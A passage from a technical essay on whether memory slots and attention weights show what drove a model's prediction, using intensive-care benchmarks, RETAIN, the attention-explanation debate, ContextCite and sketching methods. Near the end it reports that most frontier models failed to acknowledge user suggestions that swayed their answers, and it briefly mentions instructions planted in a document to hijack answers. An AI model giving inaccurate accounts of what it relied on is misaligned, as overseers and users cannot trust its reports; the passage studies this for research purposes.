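where $f_t$ is another learned gate. If hour 39's record were the number 10 and hour 40's were 6, with $f_t$ at 0.5 and the matrices leaving both unchanged, the mixture would be 8. The network spreads this over the blurred slots with soft weights, erasing and adding as a Neural Turing Machine does. Hour 40 therefore enters both banks at once.

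The printed equations lack the factor that the Neural Turing Machine uses to sharpen its focus. With eight slots, a slot that matches the key perfectly gets only 28% of the weight if the other seven are at right angles to the key. Reads from the blurred bank are therefore always broad mixtures. For the explicit bank, 28% is the probability of drawing the matching slot during training. If the draw stays random after training, the log for the same patient can differ on every run.

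The network reads the banks before writing to them, and its output depends only on what it reads. At hour 40, it reads the banks as they stood after hour 39. If blood pressure collapses at hour 40, the new measurements can change that hour's alarm only by changing the search keys, and so which records the network reads. The log for hour 40 could therefore never include hour 40 itself. Chakraborty and colleagues write that $r_t$ should also reflect the current input, so their code may differ from the equations.

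### Results on three intensive care tasks

The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, in the form that Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, prepared for comparing models. Their benchmark covers 42,276 stays of 33,798 patients, with 17 clinical variables. Chakraborty and colleagues use three of its tasks:

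- In-hospital mortality: predict from the first 48 hours whether the patient will die in hospital. There are 17,903 stays for training and 3,236 for testing, and about 13% of the patients died.
- Decompensation: predict every hour whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. There are 2,908,414 hourly examples for training and 523,208 for testing, and about 2% are positive.
- Phenotyping: determine from the whole stay which of 25 conditions the patient has. There are 35,621 stays for training and 6,281 for testing.

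The scores are AUCs (areas under the ROC curve). For mortality, the AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing gives 0.5. For phenotyping, the macro AUC is the unweighted average of the AUCs for the 25 conditions, and the micro AUC is calculated from all the individual decisions pooled together.

| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM | GRU | Explicit bank only | Explicit and blurred banks |
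|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 0.8485 | 0.8542 | 0.8575 | 0.8507 | 0.8612 |
| Decompensation | 0.8678 | 0.8927 | 0.8902 | 0.8861 | 0.8989 |
| Phenotyping, macro | 0.7385 | 0.7670 | 0.7664 | 0.7670 | 0.7598 |
| Phenotyping, micro | 0.7995 | 0.8181 | 0.8181 | 0.8181 | 0.8191 |

The full network scores best in three of the four rows, but its macro AUC for phenotyping is lower than those of the LSTM and the GRU. Without the blurred bank, the network predicts mortality only slightly better than logistic regression. This version was also hard to train, since its gradients often exploded despite the Gumbel-Softmax method, whereas the blurred bank gave the training signal an easier path.

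Chakraborty and colleagues give no confidence intervals. In the 2019 revision of the benchmark, Harutyunyan and colleagues report a mortality AUC of 0.855 for their LSTM, with a 95% interval from 0.835 to 0.873. Comparisons between models on the same patients are more precise than the width of that interval suggests. When they resampled the test set many times, an LSTM variant with an AUC of 0.862 beat the plain LSTM in 96.6% of the samples, and a variant with an AUC of 0.861 beat it in 86.3%. So the full network's lead of 0.0037 over the GRU could easily be chance, while its lead of 0.0105 over the version without the blurred bank may be real.

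For decompensation, the LSTM's interval runs only from 0.889 to 0.895, and the full network's 0.8989 lies above it. This interval may be too narrow, because the test set has about 80 hours from each stay and neighbouring hours are much alike, so resampling single hours would understate the uncertainty. None of these intervals account for differences between training runs.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe their results as state of the art and comparable to those of *Attend and Diagnose* (2017), a Transformer for clinical data, but their table doesn't include that model's scores. LSTM variants in the revised benchmark score higher than the full network on every task, with 0.870 for mortality, 0.911 for decompensation and 0.776 for phenotyping (macro).

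The phenotyping scores may also contain a copying error. The LSTM and the network with only an explicit bank have identical scores on both measures, and the GRU shares one of them. Two different networks can match to four decimals on one measure by coincidence, but a match on both is unlikely. This also affects the argument about interpretation, because Chakraborty and colleagues link the full network's heavy use of explicit memory in phenotyping to the good score of the version with only explicit memory.

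### The claim of complete traceability

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the explicit bank allows "complete traceability" because each input has its own slot. They call the version without the blurred bank completely interpretable. The explicit bank clearly meets two of the four conditions for a readable log. Each new record entirely replaces an old one, so a slot never holds more than one hour's record, and each read takes one slot. With four reads at hour 40, the log would list at most four hours.

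The network also has an advantage over the DNC because its output comes entirely from the two banks, while the DNC's controller contributes to the output directly. Without the blurred bank, past inputs could affect the output only through the explicit slots or the choice among them.

The main weakness is that the slots store $m_t$, which the controller computes from its earlier state and the previous read as well as from the current measurements. The abstract nevertheless describes the slots' content as "exact replicas" of recent events. La Rosa names the controller, the memory and the final classifier as the three sources of opacity in memory networks. As with the DNC, a slot's label therefore gives only the time at which the controller wrote the record.

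The log can even list information from one hour under another hour. Suppose the network evicts hour 12 at hour 20 and blends it into the blurred bank. At hour 30 it reads that bank, and at hour 31 the controller receives the result and writes a new record. If the network reads this record at hour 40, the log lists hour 31. The doctor would remember the loose sensor and discount the alarm, even though part of the record came from the fall in blood pressure at hour 12.

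With the blurred bank in place, most hours have no slot in the explicit bank. If the explicit bank has eight slots, it holds eight of the previous 39 hours when the network reads at hour 40. The other 31 can still affect the alarm through the blurred bank and through later records.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose the gate as a measure of how much each prediction relies on explicit memory, and argue that a higher average gate value makes the network easier to interpret. But the gate value doesn't reflect the size of what it multiplies. Suppose that, for one entry of $r_t$, the explicit bank's value is 2 and the blurred bank's is 30. At a gate value of 0.9, the explicit bank contributes 1.8 and the blurred bank 3, so most of the entry comes from the blurred bank. The normalised weights in the glucose forecaster left out the scale of the contributions in much the same way.

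The network's equations provide a better measure. Wherever ReLU passes a positive number, the entry is the sum of an explicit term, a blurred term and a constant. Multiplying these by the last layer's weights splits the score exactly between the two banks, with the gate held fixed. The doctor still wouldn't know which hours the blurred share came from.

The evidence for interpretability comes from one patient per task. For each patient, Chakraborty and colleagues plot which hours the eight slots held over time and how the gate moved in each of the four reads. In the plots, the network kept some distant hours for long periods. The gate stayed near the middle for the mortality patient and favoured explicit memory for the phenotyping patient, but this difference could reflect the patients as much as the tasks. The researchers didn't remove or alter any hour to see whether the prediction changed.

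Researchers could use a removal test to determine how far to trust the log. They would first alter the measurements from a single hour, rerun the whole network and note the change in the prediction. They would then restore the measurements and replace only the record in that hour's slot with the one the altered measurements had produced. If the slot carries all of the hour's influence, the prediction will change by the same amount both times. Any difference has to come from another route, such as the blurred bank or a later record, or from a different choice of slots. Repeating both runs with the original slot choices held fixed would separate the effect of slot choice from that of the other routes.

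One would also need to alter hours that the log doesn't list. If altering them changes the prediction as much as altering the listed ones, the log is of little use to the doctor. Altering each of the 48 hours for every patient in the mortality test set would take about 155,000 runs, which is feasible for such a small network.

### Storing the inputs themselves

A network can avoid mixed records by computing each one from a single event. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) had already done this for patients' visits to a doctor. Each visit $j$ is a vector $x_j$ of medical codes, and the model turns it into $v_j = W_{emb}\, x_j$, which depends on no other visit. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a single weight $\alpha_j$ per visit, and a softmax makes these weights add up to 1. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$ that scales each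 entry of $v_j$. The model adds up the weighted visits and applies one linear layer with weights $W$ to get the score.

Because everything after the weights is linear, one can divide the score exactly among all the codes in all the visits. The contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column of the matrix that belongs to the code. The contributions and a constant add up to the score, which a logistic function then turns into a probability.

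Choi and colleagues tested the model on predicting heart failure, with 3,884 cases and 28,903 controls. Its AUC was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression. The standard deviations were about 0.008, so the exact formula did not visibly reduce performance there. *DeepMPM*, which presents a later model for predicting mortality, lists an AUC of 0.8268 for RETAIN and 0.8326 for an LSTM. That difference is also smaller than the standard deviations, which were again about 0.008.

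The formula holds the weights fixed, but they come from recurrent networks that read the other visits. Suppose two visits would add 4 and 2 to the score at full weight, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. They contribute 3 and 0.5, so the score is 3.5. If we delete the second visit, the softmax gives the first one a weight of 1 and the score rises to 4, even if nothing else changes. The second visit's calculated contribution is 0.5, but including it lowers the score by 0.5, a reversal of sign like the one under the delta rule.

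An example from Choi and colleagues shows that the weights change with new information. When they added two heart drugs to one patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs' own negative contributions explain only part of this drop, because the positive contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. When the researchers reversed the order of the patient's visits without changing the codes, the risk fell to 9.0%. In this design, order can affect the prediction only through the weights.

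In *Identifying Sub-Phenotypes of Acute Kidney Injury*, Xu, Chou and colleagues (2019) used a memory network with the end-to-end design and one slot per input to predict whether a patient's kidneys would be injured in the next seven days. Their data covered 37,486 intensive care stays. They averaged the measurements over two-hour windows, which gives 12 windows for the first day. Each window's slot holds linear transformations of its averages. An LSTM reads the clinical notes and produces the query, which the network uses to read the slots with soft attention.

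With 24 hours of data, the AUC was 0.7753, compared with 0.7431 for an LSTM that also received both measurements and notes. The standard deviations were about 0.01. Each slot is easy to trace because no other window affects its content. But the query also goes directly into the prediction, so the notes can affect the prediction in a way that the log of reads would miss. This direct effect probably matters a good deal, since notes alone gave an AUC of 0.6998 and measurements alone gave 0.7099. Xu and colleagues used the network to sort patients into groups and didn't test whether its read weights explain individual predictions.

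| Design | Own record for each event | Content from that event only | Few records per read | No other route, apart from the choice of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bank only | Until eviction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit and blurred banks | In the explicit bank, until eviction | No | In the explicit bank | No |
| RETAIN | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kidney injury network | For measurements, by window | Yes | If the network learns it | No, because of the notes |

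### Clinical memory since 2025

Designers of recent clinical systems built on language models face the same choice between separate records and a compact state. *ReLMem* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a compact state. After each hospital visit, the model computes a new memory from the old one and the visit, then replaces the old memory with the new one, which is the same size. It predicts medication almost as accurately as a model that keeps the full history, and it needs 97.1% less storage. The memory has slots, but any slot can combine information from all the visits, and earlier visits can affect the prediction only through this blend.

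Other systems keep both kinds of memory. *Traj-CoA* (2025) predicts lung cancer risk with a chain of language model agents. Each agent reads part of the record and passes on a summary. Because early events can drop out of the summaries, the agents also save relevant events with their dates in a separate list. The last agent receives this list and the final summary. To avoid duplicates, each agent sees the latest entries and adds only what is new. A repeated finding may therefore appear only once, under its first date, even if a later mention would have been enough for the same prediction. *RealICU* (2026) describes an intensive care agent that keeps the latest raw observations along with trends, a compressed account of the stay, and hypotheses about the patient.

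A memory can also hold records of other patients. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) retrieves similar cases from a bank, but averages them before the model uses them. Reviewers can list the retrieved cases and each one's share of the average, but the list doesn't show how much the average affected the prediction.

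*GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the model most similar to the explicit-blurred network. The model compresses the patient's whole record into a fixed-size global memory and keeps a limited number of selected events in a local memory. The language model reads both through gates that have one learned value per layer, so the gates are the same for every patient. It cites findings from the record before it answers, and its training rewards citations that match an event in the record. Shin and Kim point out that such a match measures support, not causation.

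They also ran the kind of test that the 2020 work lacks. They removed the local slots behind the cited findings and had the model answer again, then did the same with comparable slots it hadn't cited. Removing the cited slots had no detectable effect on the answer, but the local memory did influence which findings the model cited.

This doesn't show that the cited events were irrelevant. Their slots come from an encoder that reads the whole record in both directions, so other slots can also contain information about those events, and the global memory already did. Testing the events themselves would require deleting them from the record before encoding.

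## Whether read weights show what mattered

Suppose a network keeps one record per hour, and its log for hour 40 shows a read weight of 0.9 on hour 12's slot. The doctor might reason as follows:

1. The network read this slot with a high weight.
2. The slot stands for hour 12.
3. Therefore hour 12 mattered for the alarm.

Anyone with the model can check the first statement. Whether the second is true depends on how the network fills its slots. Even if both are true, the conclusion follows only with an unstated premise, that a high read weight also means a large influence on the output.

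The unstated premise can fail when a slot with a low weight holds a large value. Suppose hour 12's slot holds 0.1 and has a weight of 0.9, while hour 31's slot holds 20 and has a weight of 0.1. The read returns 0.09 + 2 = 2.09, and about 96% of it comes from hour 31's slot. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a fix by Kobayashi and co-authors, who account for the size of the stored vector as well as its weight. Here that gives 0.09 for hour 12 and 2 for hour 31.

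But hour 12 still matters in another way. If we delete its slot, the softmax gives hour 31 all the weight and the read jumps to 20. For a single soft read $r$, the effect of deleting slot $i$, with weight $a_i$ and content $v_i$, is

$$r - r_{\text{without } i} = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(v_i - r)$$

For hour 12 this is 9 × (0.1 − 2.09), or about −17.9. If the slot's content had equalled the read, deleting the slot would not have changed the read, whatever its weight. But a slot with a weight of 0.01 can move the read by only about 1% of the difference between its content and the read. The doctor can therefore learn more from a low weight than from a high one, at least about this one read.

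### The dispute of 2019

In 2019, Jain and Wallace made the best-known objection to treating attention weights as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe Jain and Wallace's experiments and reply to the objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). The experiments tested networks on eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. Each network read a text with a recurrent layer, then averaged the layer's states using attention weights. Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The weights correlated only weakly with either measure, although the two measures correlated well with each other.

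Jain and Wallace then changed only the weights, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They first shuffled the weights at random. For each text, they also looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction, and these were easy to find. They concluded that the original weights could not be a faithful explanation, since quite different ones would have led to the same result.

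Averaging makes alternatives like these likely. If three slots hold 2, 4 and 6, weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 return 4, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The film reviews in one dataset had 179 tokens on average, and the network reduced all the states for each review to one score. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that weights can be one explanation even if others are possible. This seems right for the doctor's question. A network that used the first set of weights depended on the 6, because changing it to 8 would have raised the read to 5. With the second set, the read would have stayed at 4, but the network didn't use that set.

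Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation test convincing and objected only to the search. A network learns its read weights together with its other parameters, so weights chosen freely for each text may not belong to any trainable network. They ran four experiments on binary classification tasks.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests a network with all the weights fixed to be equal. On two news datasets, F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. A network that performs almost as well without learned weights is a poor test of whether its weights explain anything. The paper also reports retraining the network with eight random seeds. The weights barely changed on short film-review sentences but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, so those weights depended partly on the random seed.

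In the third experiment, a simpler network processed each word separately and combined the results using preset weights. Some of these weights came from the original LSTM. Others came from the adversary in the fourth experiment, a model trained to match the LSTM's predictions with weights as different as possible from the LSTM's. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, its own weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
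|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. But the experiment shows only that they pick out words that predict the label across the dataset. Such a word may not have influenced the LSTM's output for a given text.

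Adversaries with very different weights did exist. On the diabetes data, one matched the original's F1 score of 0.775 with an average divergence between the weights of 0.41, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But changing the weights made the adversaries imitate the original less accurately than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. The doctor wants a faithful one, and their experiments give her little reassurance that attention provides it.

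One of their examples also raises doubts about what a slot contains. For a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on a single, seemingly arbitrary word, and the network still rated the review positive with a score above 0.998. The recurrent layer read the text in both directions, so the state at that word probably already contained information about the praise. If so, the search could move the weights freely partly because many slots held the same information.

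According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weights by removing tokens and recording how soon the decision flipped. Rankings that combined each weight with its gradient predicted importance better than rankings by weight alone.

### Slots that mix tokens

Above a Transformer's first layer, each record mixes several tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the vector at each position. A token's contribution to its own position fell steadily with depth, though it usually remained the largest.

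The largest contributor to a position may still contribute little. In a text of 58 tokens, the average length in Brunner and colleagues' data, a token could contribute 10% to its own position and each of the others about 1.6%. It would be by far the largest contributor, but 90% of the record would come from elsewhere. Brunner and colleagues could also identify the original token from the vector in most cases, though less reliably in later layers. As with other probes, this shows only that the token has left a trace, and the record may still contain much else. They point out that adding up the attention to a position over several layers assumes that the position means the same thing in each layer, when it may hold a different mixture in each.

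They also proved that the weights are not unique. Let $a$ be the row of weights for one read, and let $T$ be a matrix with one row per token, containing what that token would add to the output at full weight. Then

$$(a + \tilde a)\,T = a\,T \quad \text{whenever} \quad \tilde a\,T = 0$$

Each value vector in a BERT attention head has 64 entries, so at most 64 rows of $T$ can be linearly independent. For any text of 66 or more tokens, some change $\tilde a$ to the weights therefore leaves the output the same and keeps the weights' sum at 1. A small enough change also keeps every weight from becoming negative. The three slots with 2, 4 and 6 are an example of this where each value has one entry.

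Brunner and colleagues therefore propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, raw weights peak at a marker that separates sentences. This peak disappears in effective attention, so the model was giving high weights to a marker that didn't affect its output.

Effective attention can also mislead, because its largest weight may fall on a slot that the network didn't read. Suppose the network reads the values 2, 4 and 6 with weights of 0, 1 and 0, which returns 4. The effective weights are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which also return 4, but the largest is on the 6, which the network didn't read. Effective attention is the smallest set of weights that gives the same output, and the network may have used a different set. The proof rules out inferring the actual weights from the output, but the doctor doesn't need to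 infer them, because an analyst who has the model can record them.

### Weights in current language models

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares attention with behaviour when a model is told not to use a particular word. Where most of the failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

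*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five texts inserted to change a model's behaviour. The text that drew the most attention had no effect, and the only one that had an effect ranked third in attention. The comparison covers only 36 matched cases and takes its attention weights from a single layer.

Weights do better in removal tests on some tasks. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ranked the tokens in a prompt with several methods. They blanked the highest-ranked tokens and measured the probability of the correct next token, then blanked all the others instead. A good ranking gives a low probability in the first case and a high one in the second, and the score is the difference. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

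| Ranking | Completing a fact | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

For questions about a passage, averaged weights come within 2.4 points of the method Jantsch and colleagues propose. The answer is usually a short phrase from the passage, so the model mainly has to find and copy it, and the tokens it reads are probably the ones that matter. In a film review, the evidence is spread out, and the weights do much worse. Rollout does worse than the plain average on all three tasks.

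### Removing parts of the context

When a language model answers a question about a document in its context, one can find out which sentences led to the answer by removing sentences and seeing how the answer's probability changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for this that needs fewer model runs than the document has sentences.

They keep the model's original answer and draw random versions of the document, each of which keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability. For each version, they compute the probability $f(v)$ that the model would give the original answer, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. They then fit a weighted sum:

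$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The logarithm turns a probability between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, which suits a sum better. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, fits these weights.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Ordinarily, 32 equations can't determine 98 unknowns, but the method works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If an answer depended on 60 of the 98, no fit with 32 runs could find them all reliably.

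Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest after 32 runs lowered the answer's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by gradients, similarity of meaning or attention weights. Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so they may not work for a new model. When the researchers planted instructions in the document to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

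Random removal also handles repetition better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the left side of the equation is 4 if at least one of them stays and 0 if neither does. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so each would score 0. With random removal, the average is 4 when the first sentence stays and 2 when it goes, because the second is still there half the time. Each sentence therefore scores 2 (ignoring the slight shrinkage from LASSO), which is also its Shapley value. However, random removal gives the model documents with about half their sentences missing, and the model may process those differently from the full text.

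When ContextCite explains one statement in a longer answer, it leaves the earlier part of the answer in place, which can hide an influence. For example, a model might write "pressure fell at hour 12" and then conclude that the patient is at risk. If hour 12 is removed from the document, the model can still read the earlier sentence, so the conclusion may hardly change even though it depends on hour 12.

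In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) address this by attributing each generated token to earlier generated tokens as well as to the prompt. They set negative scores to zero, scale the rest to add up to 1, multiply the scores along each path back to the prompt, and add the results. Suppose the conclusion's direct scores are 0.2 for hour 12 and 0.8 for the sentence about pressure, and that sentence's scores are 0.7 for hour 12 and 0.3 for hour 31. Hour 12's total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, and hour 31, which had no direct influence, gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. They report average improvements of up to 40% on tests of faithfulness. However, an hour that made the conclusion less likely would get no score, and the scaling hides how strong the total influence was.

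### An algorithm with a guarantee

ContextCite has no accuracy guarantee. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the narrower task of estimating the effect of removing each token on its own. Measuring these effects directly takes one run per token.

They replace removal with a dial for each token, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked), which acts on the attention scores. Let $\phi$ be the measured output, such as the log-probability of the answer. With token $i$ fully masked and all others present, a Taylor series around the complete prompt gives

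$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + T^{(1)}_i + T^{(2)}_{ii} + T^{(3)}_{iii} + \cdots$$

A single backward pass gives $T^{(1)}_i$, the gradient, for every token at once. The second-order terms form a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, 100 million entries for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, but only the diagonal matters here. To estimate it, they draw a random number $g_j$ for each token, with mean 0 and mean square 1, and use the fact that

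$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g_i \sum_j T^{(2)}_{ij}\, g_j\Big] = T^{(2)}_{ii}$$

All the other products average to zero. One can compute the sums for all tokens at once, without writing out the table, so each random draw covers the whole prompt. The algorithm uses complex random numbers, which extend the same trick to the higher terms. For the few tokens whose estimates look noisiest, it does the removal directly.

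The number of runs grows with $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the error, and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. For errors of 0.1 and 0.01, the formula gives about 15 and 215 runs, times a constant. With a probability of 0.99, the error in every estimate is then at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that queries the model this way can succeed with substantially fewer runs.

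| Method | Runs of the model | What it estimates | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each part in turn | One per part | Effect of removing that part alone | Exact |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the tests | Average effect under random removals | None |
| Sketching | Set by the error allowed, not by the length | Effect of masking each token alone | Small error with probability 0.99, if the model is stable |

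A sketching run also takes more compute than an ordinary one, because it computes derivatives. For a document of 98 sentences, removing them one by one would probably be simpler. The algorithm becomes worth using with prompts of many thousands of tokens.

The guarantee depends on stability, meaning that the higher terms of the series shrink quickly however long the prompt is. Roughly, it must be possible to predict the effect of full masking from the model's behaviour near the complete prompt. If the output stayed flat until a token was 80% masked and then fell sharply, all the derivatives at the complete prompt would be zero, and no number of random draws there could detect the fall. Liaw and colleagues found that the terms shrank in a way consistent with stability, and their estimates were accurate on a small retrieval task with a 1-billion-parameter model. It isn't clear whether this holds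 for much larger models. Even perfect estimates would miss a fact that the prompt states twice.

### Facts that the model already knows

One of the two copies of a fact can be in the model's parameters. Suppose the context includes a treatment guideline that the model also saw in training. The model gives the recommended treatment, but it might have given the same answer without the guideline in its context.

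Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that the output alone can't show whether a model read a fact in its context or recalled it from training. They ran nine language models with and without a Wikipedia passage in the context, then used the difference in internal states between the two runs to predict whether the passage was in the training data. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the probability of the text.

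This detects earlier exposure to a document. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show which source the model used for a given answer, and it doesn't measure how often models answer from training. The labels may also be unreliable. Yu and colleagues labeled passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen, but the models are from 2024 or later and may well have been trained on both. The signal persisted in a check with passages on similar topics but collapsed on another dataset, so it may partly reflect differences between older and newer articles.

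Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, control what the model knows by comparing a base model with a version they trained further on the relevant documents. They apply four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to both. On a measure of agreement where 1 means identical rankings, the rankings for the two versions of Llama 3 8B scored between 0.36 and 0.43, depending on the method. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average.

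They also built a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from the documents used in the further training and three from documents the model had never seen. They adapted the four methods to label each passage as known or new, and concluded that none could separate the two sources by its scores.

Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model can already answer without it. I don't think this follows if the score is supposed to measure the effect of removing the passage. The further training produced a different model, which may really depend less on the passage. A score near zero is then correct but easy to misread, because it can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that it supports the answer but the model could answer without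 it.

Deleting a fact from a model's parameters is harder than deleting a sentence from its context, but one can alter the passage instead. If a guideline in the context gives 500 ml and the model answers 500 ml, one can change the guideline to 400 ml and run the model again. An answer of 400 ml shows that the model can follow the document when it conflicts with what is stored in its parameters, but not what the model relied on when the two agreed.

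### Asking the model what it relied on

The simplest approach would be to have the model name its sources. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such statements are true. They gave models questions along with information that pointed to an answer, such as a user's suggestion, and told the models to end with a line stating what they had relied on. They then removed the information and ran each question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer it pointed to but gave that answer at most once in the new runs. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer three or four times in the new runs, or hadn't given it originally. They dropped the remaining cases, where the model repeated its original answer in two of the four runs, so the test leaves out some of the hardest cases.

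Eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracies on influential and non-influential cases) of 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also acknowledged 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models, each on its own answers, after correcting the last line of each answer to match the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning didn't have this effect. One such model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer, which is the part users see.

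These gains are less impressive than they look, because a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does this well mainly because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion by themselves. The trained models did better than the rule among answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule is useless because it credits the suggestion every time. But the trained model examined most closely was still wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, about one in six, mostly because it mistook agreement with the suggestion for dependence on it. Training on user suggestions alone also made its statements about other kinds of information less accurate.

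Like the citations in a summary, a statement such as "I relied on hour 12" needs to be checked by removing hour 12 and seeing whether the output changes. Such statements also have the same limitation as the test that produced the training labels. If the model would have given the same answer without the document, the correct last line is "none", even if the document fully supports the answer.

### Removing a record

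Separate records make this kind of test easier. With one record per hour, the doctor can delete hour 12's record just before the read at hour 40, keep everything else the same, and recompute the alarm. A blended state has no separate record to delete, so she generally has to leave out hour 12 and recompute the 28 hours that followed. Recomputing tests all of hour 12's effects, whereas deleting the record tests only the effect through that record.

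She can also delete records in groups to catch redundant hours, and the read weights can still help her choose which ones to group. If the network makes a single read and 32 of the 40 slots have weights close to zero, deleting any one of those 32 can hardly change the result unless its content is extreme. She can then test the remaining eight records singly and in pairs with 36 runs.

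## What easier attribution costs in accuracy

With separate records, the doctor can delete an hour and recompute the alarm, but she probably wouldn't want the network if its alarms were less reliable. On the clinical tasks described earlier, most of the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Researchers have compared language models more thoroughly, and in those comparisons how much accuracy is lost depends largely on the task. Separate records help most when a model has to reproduce an earlier item exactly, and much less when it has to summarize a long history.

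### Exact recall

Suppose a model reads a string of 11 bits and is then asked for the bit at one position. If its state can hold only 10 bits, the state has 1,024 possible values, but there are 2,048 possible strings, so at least two strings must lead to the same state. If the model is asked about a position where those two strings differ, it gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. Letting it reason in writing first doesn't help, because it has to write from the same state.

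Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves a limit of this kind for models built only from Gated DeltaNet layers, which add a forgetting gate to the delta rule. The model has to combine one bit of the string, which the question names at the end, with the parity of the whole string (whether it has an odd or even number of ones). If the string has $n$ bits and each of the state's $D$ entries can take $|Q|$ different values, the model can succeed only if

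$$D \log_2 |Q| \ge n - 1$$

The bound is $n-1$ rather than $n$ because flipping every bit of a string can leave all the correct answers unchanged. An attention layer that keeps every token avoids this bound because its memory grows by one record with each bit.

The limit on what a state can store rarely explains by itself why trained models fail. A state of 1,024 16-bit numbers could in principle hold 16,384 bits, yet some layers that Boesch and Wee tested with a state of that size did badly on a table of only 32 pairs. Performance also depends on interference and on what the model has learned to keep.

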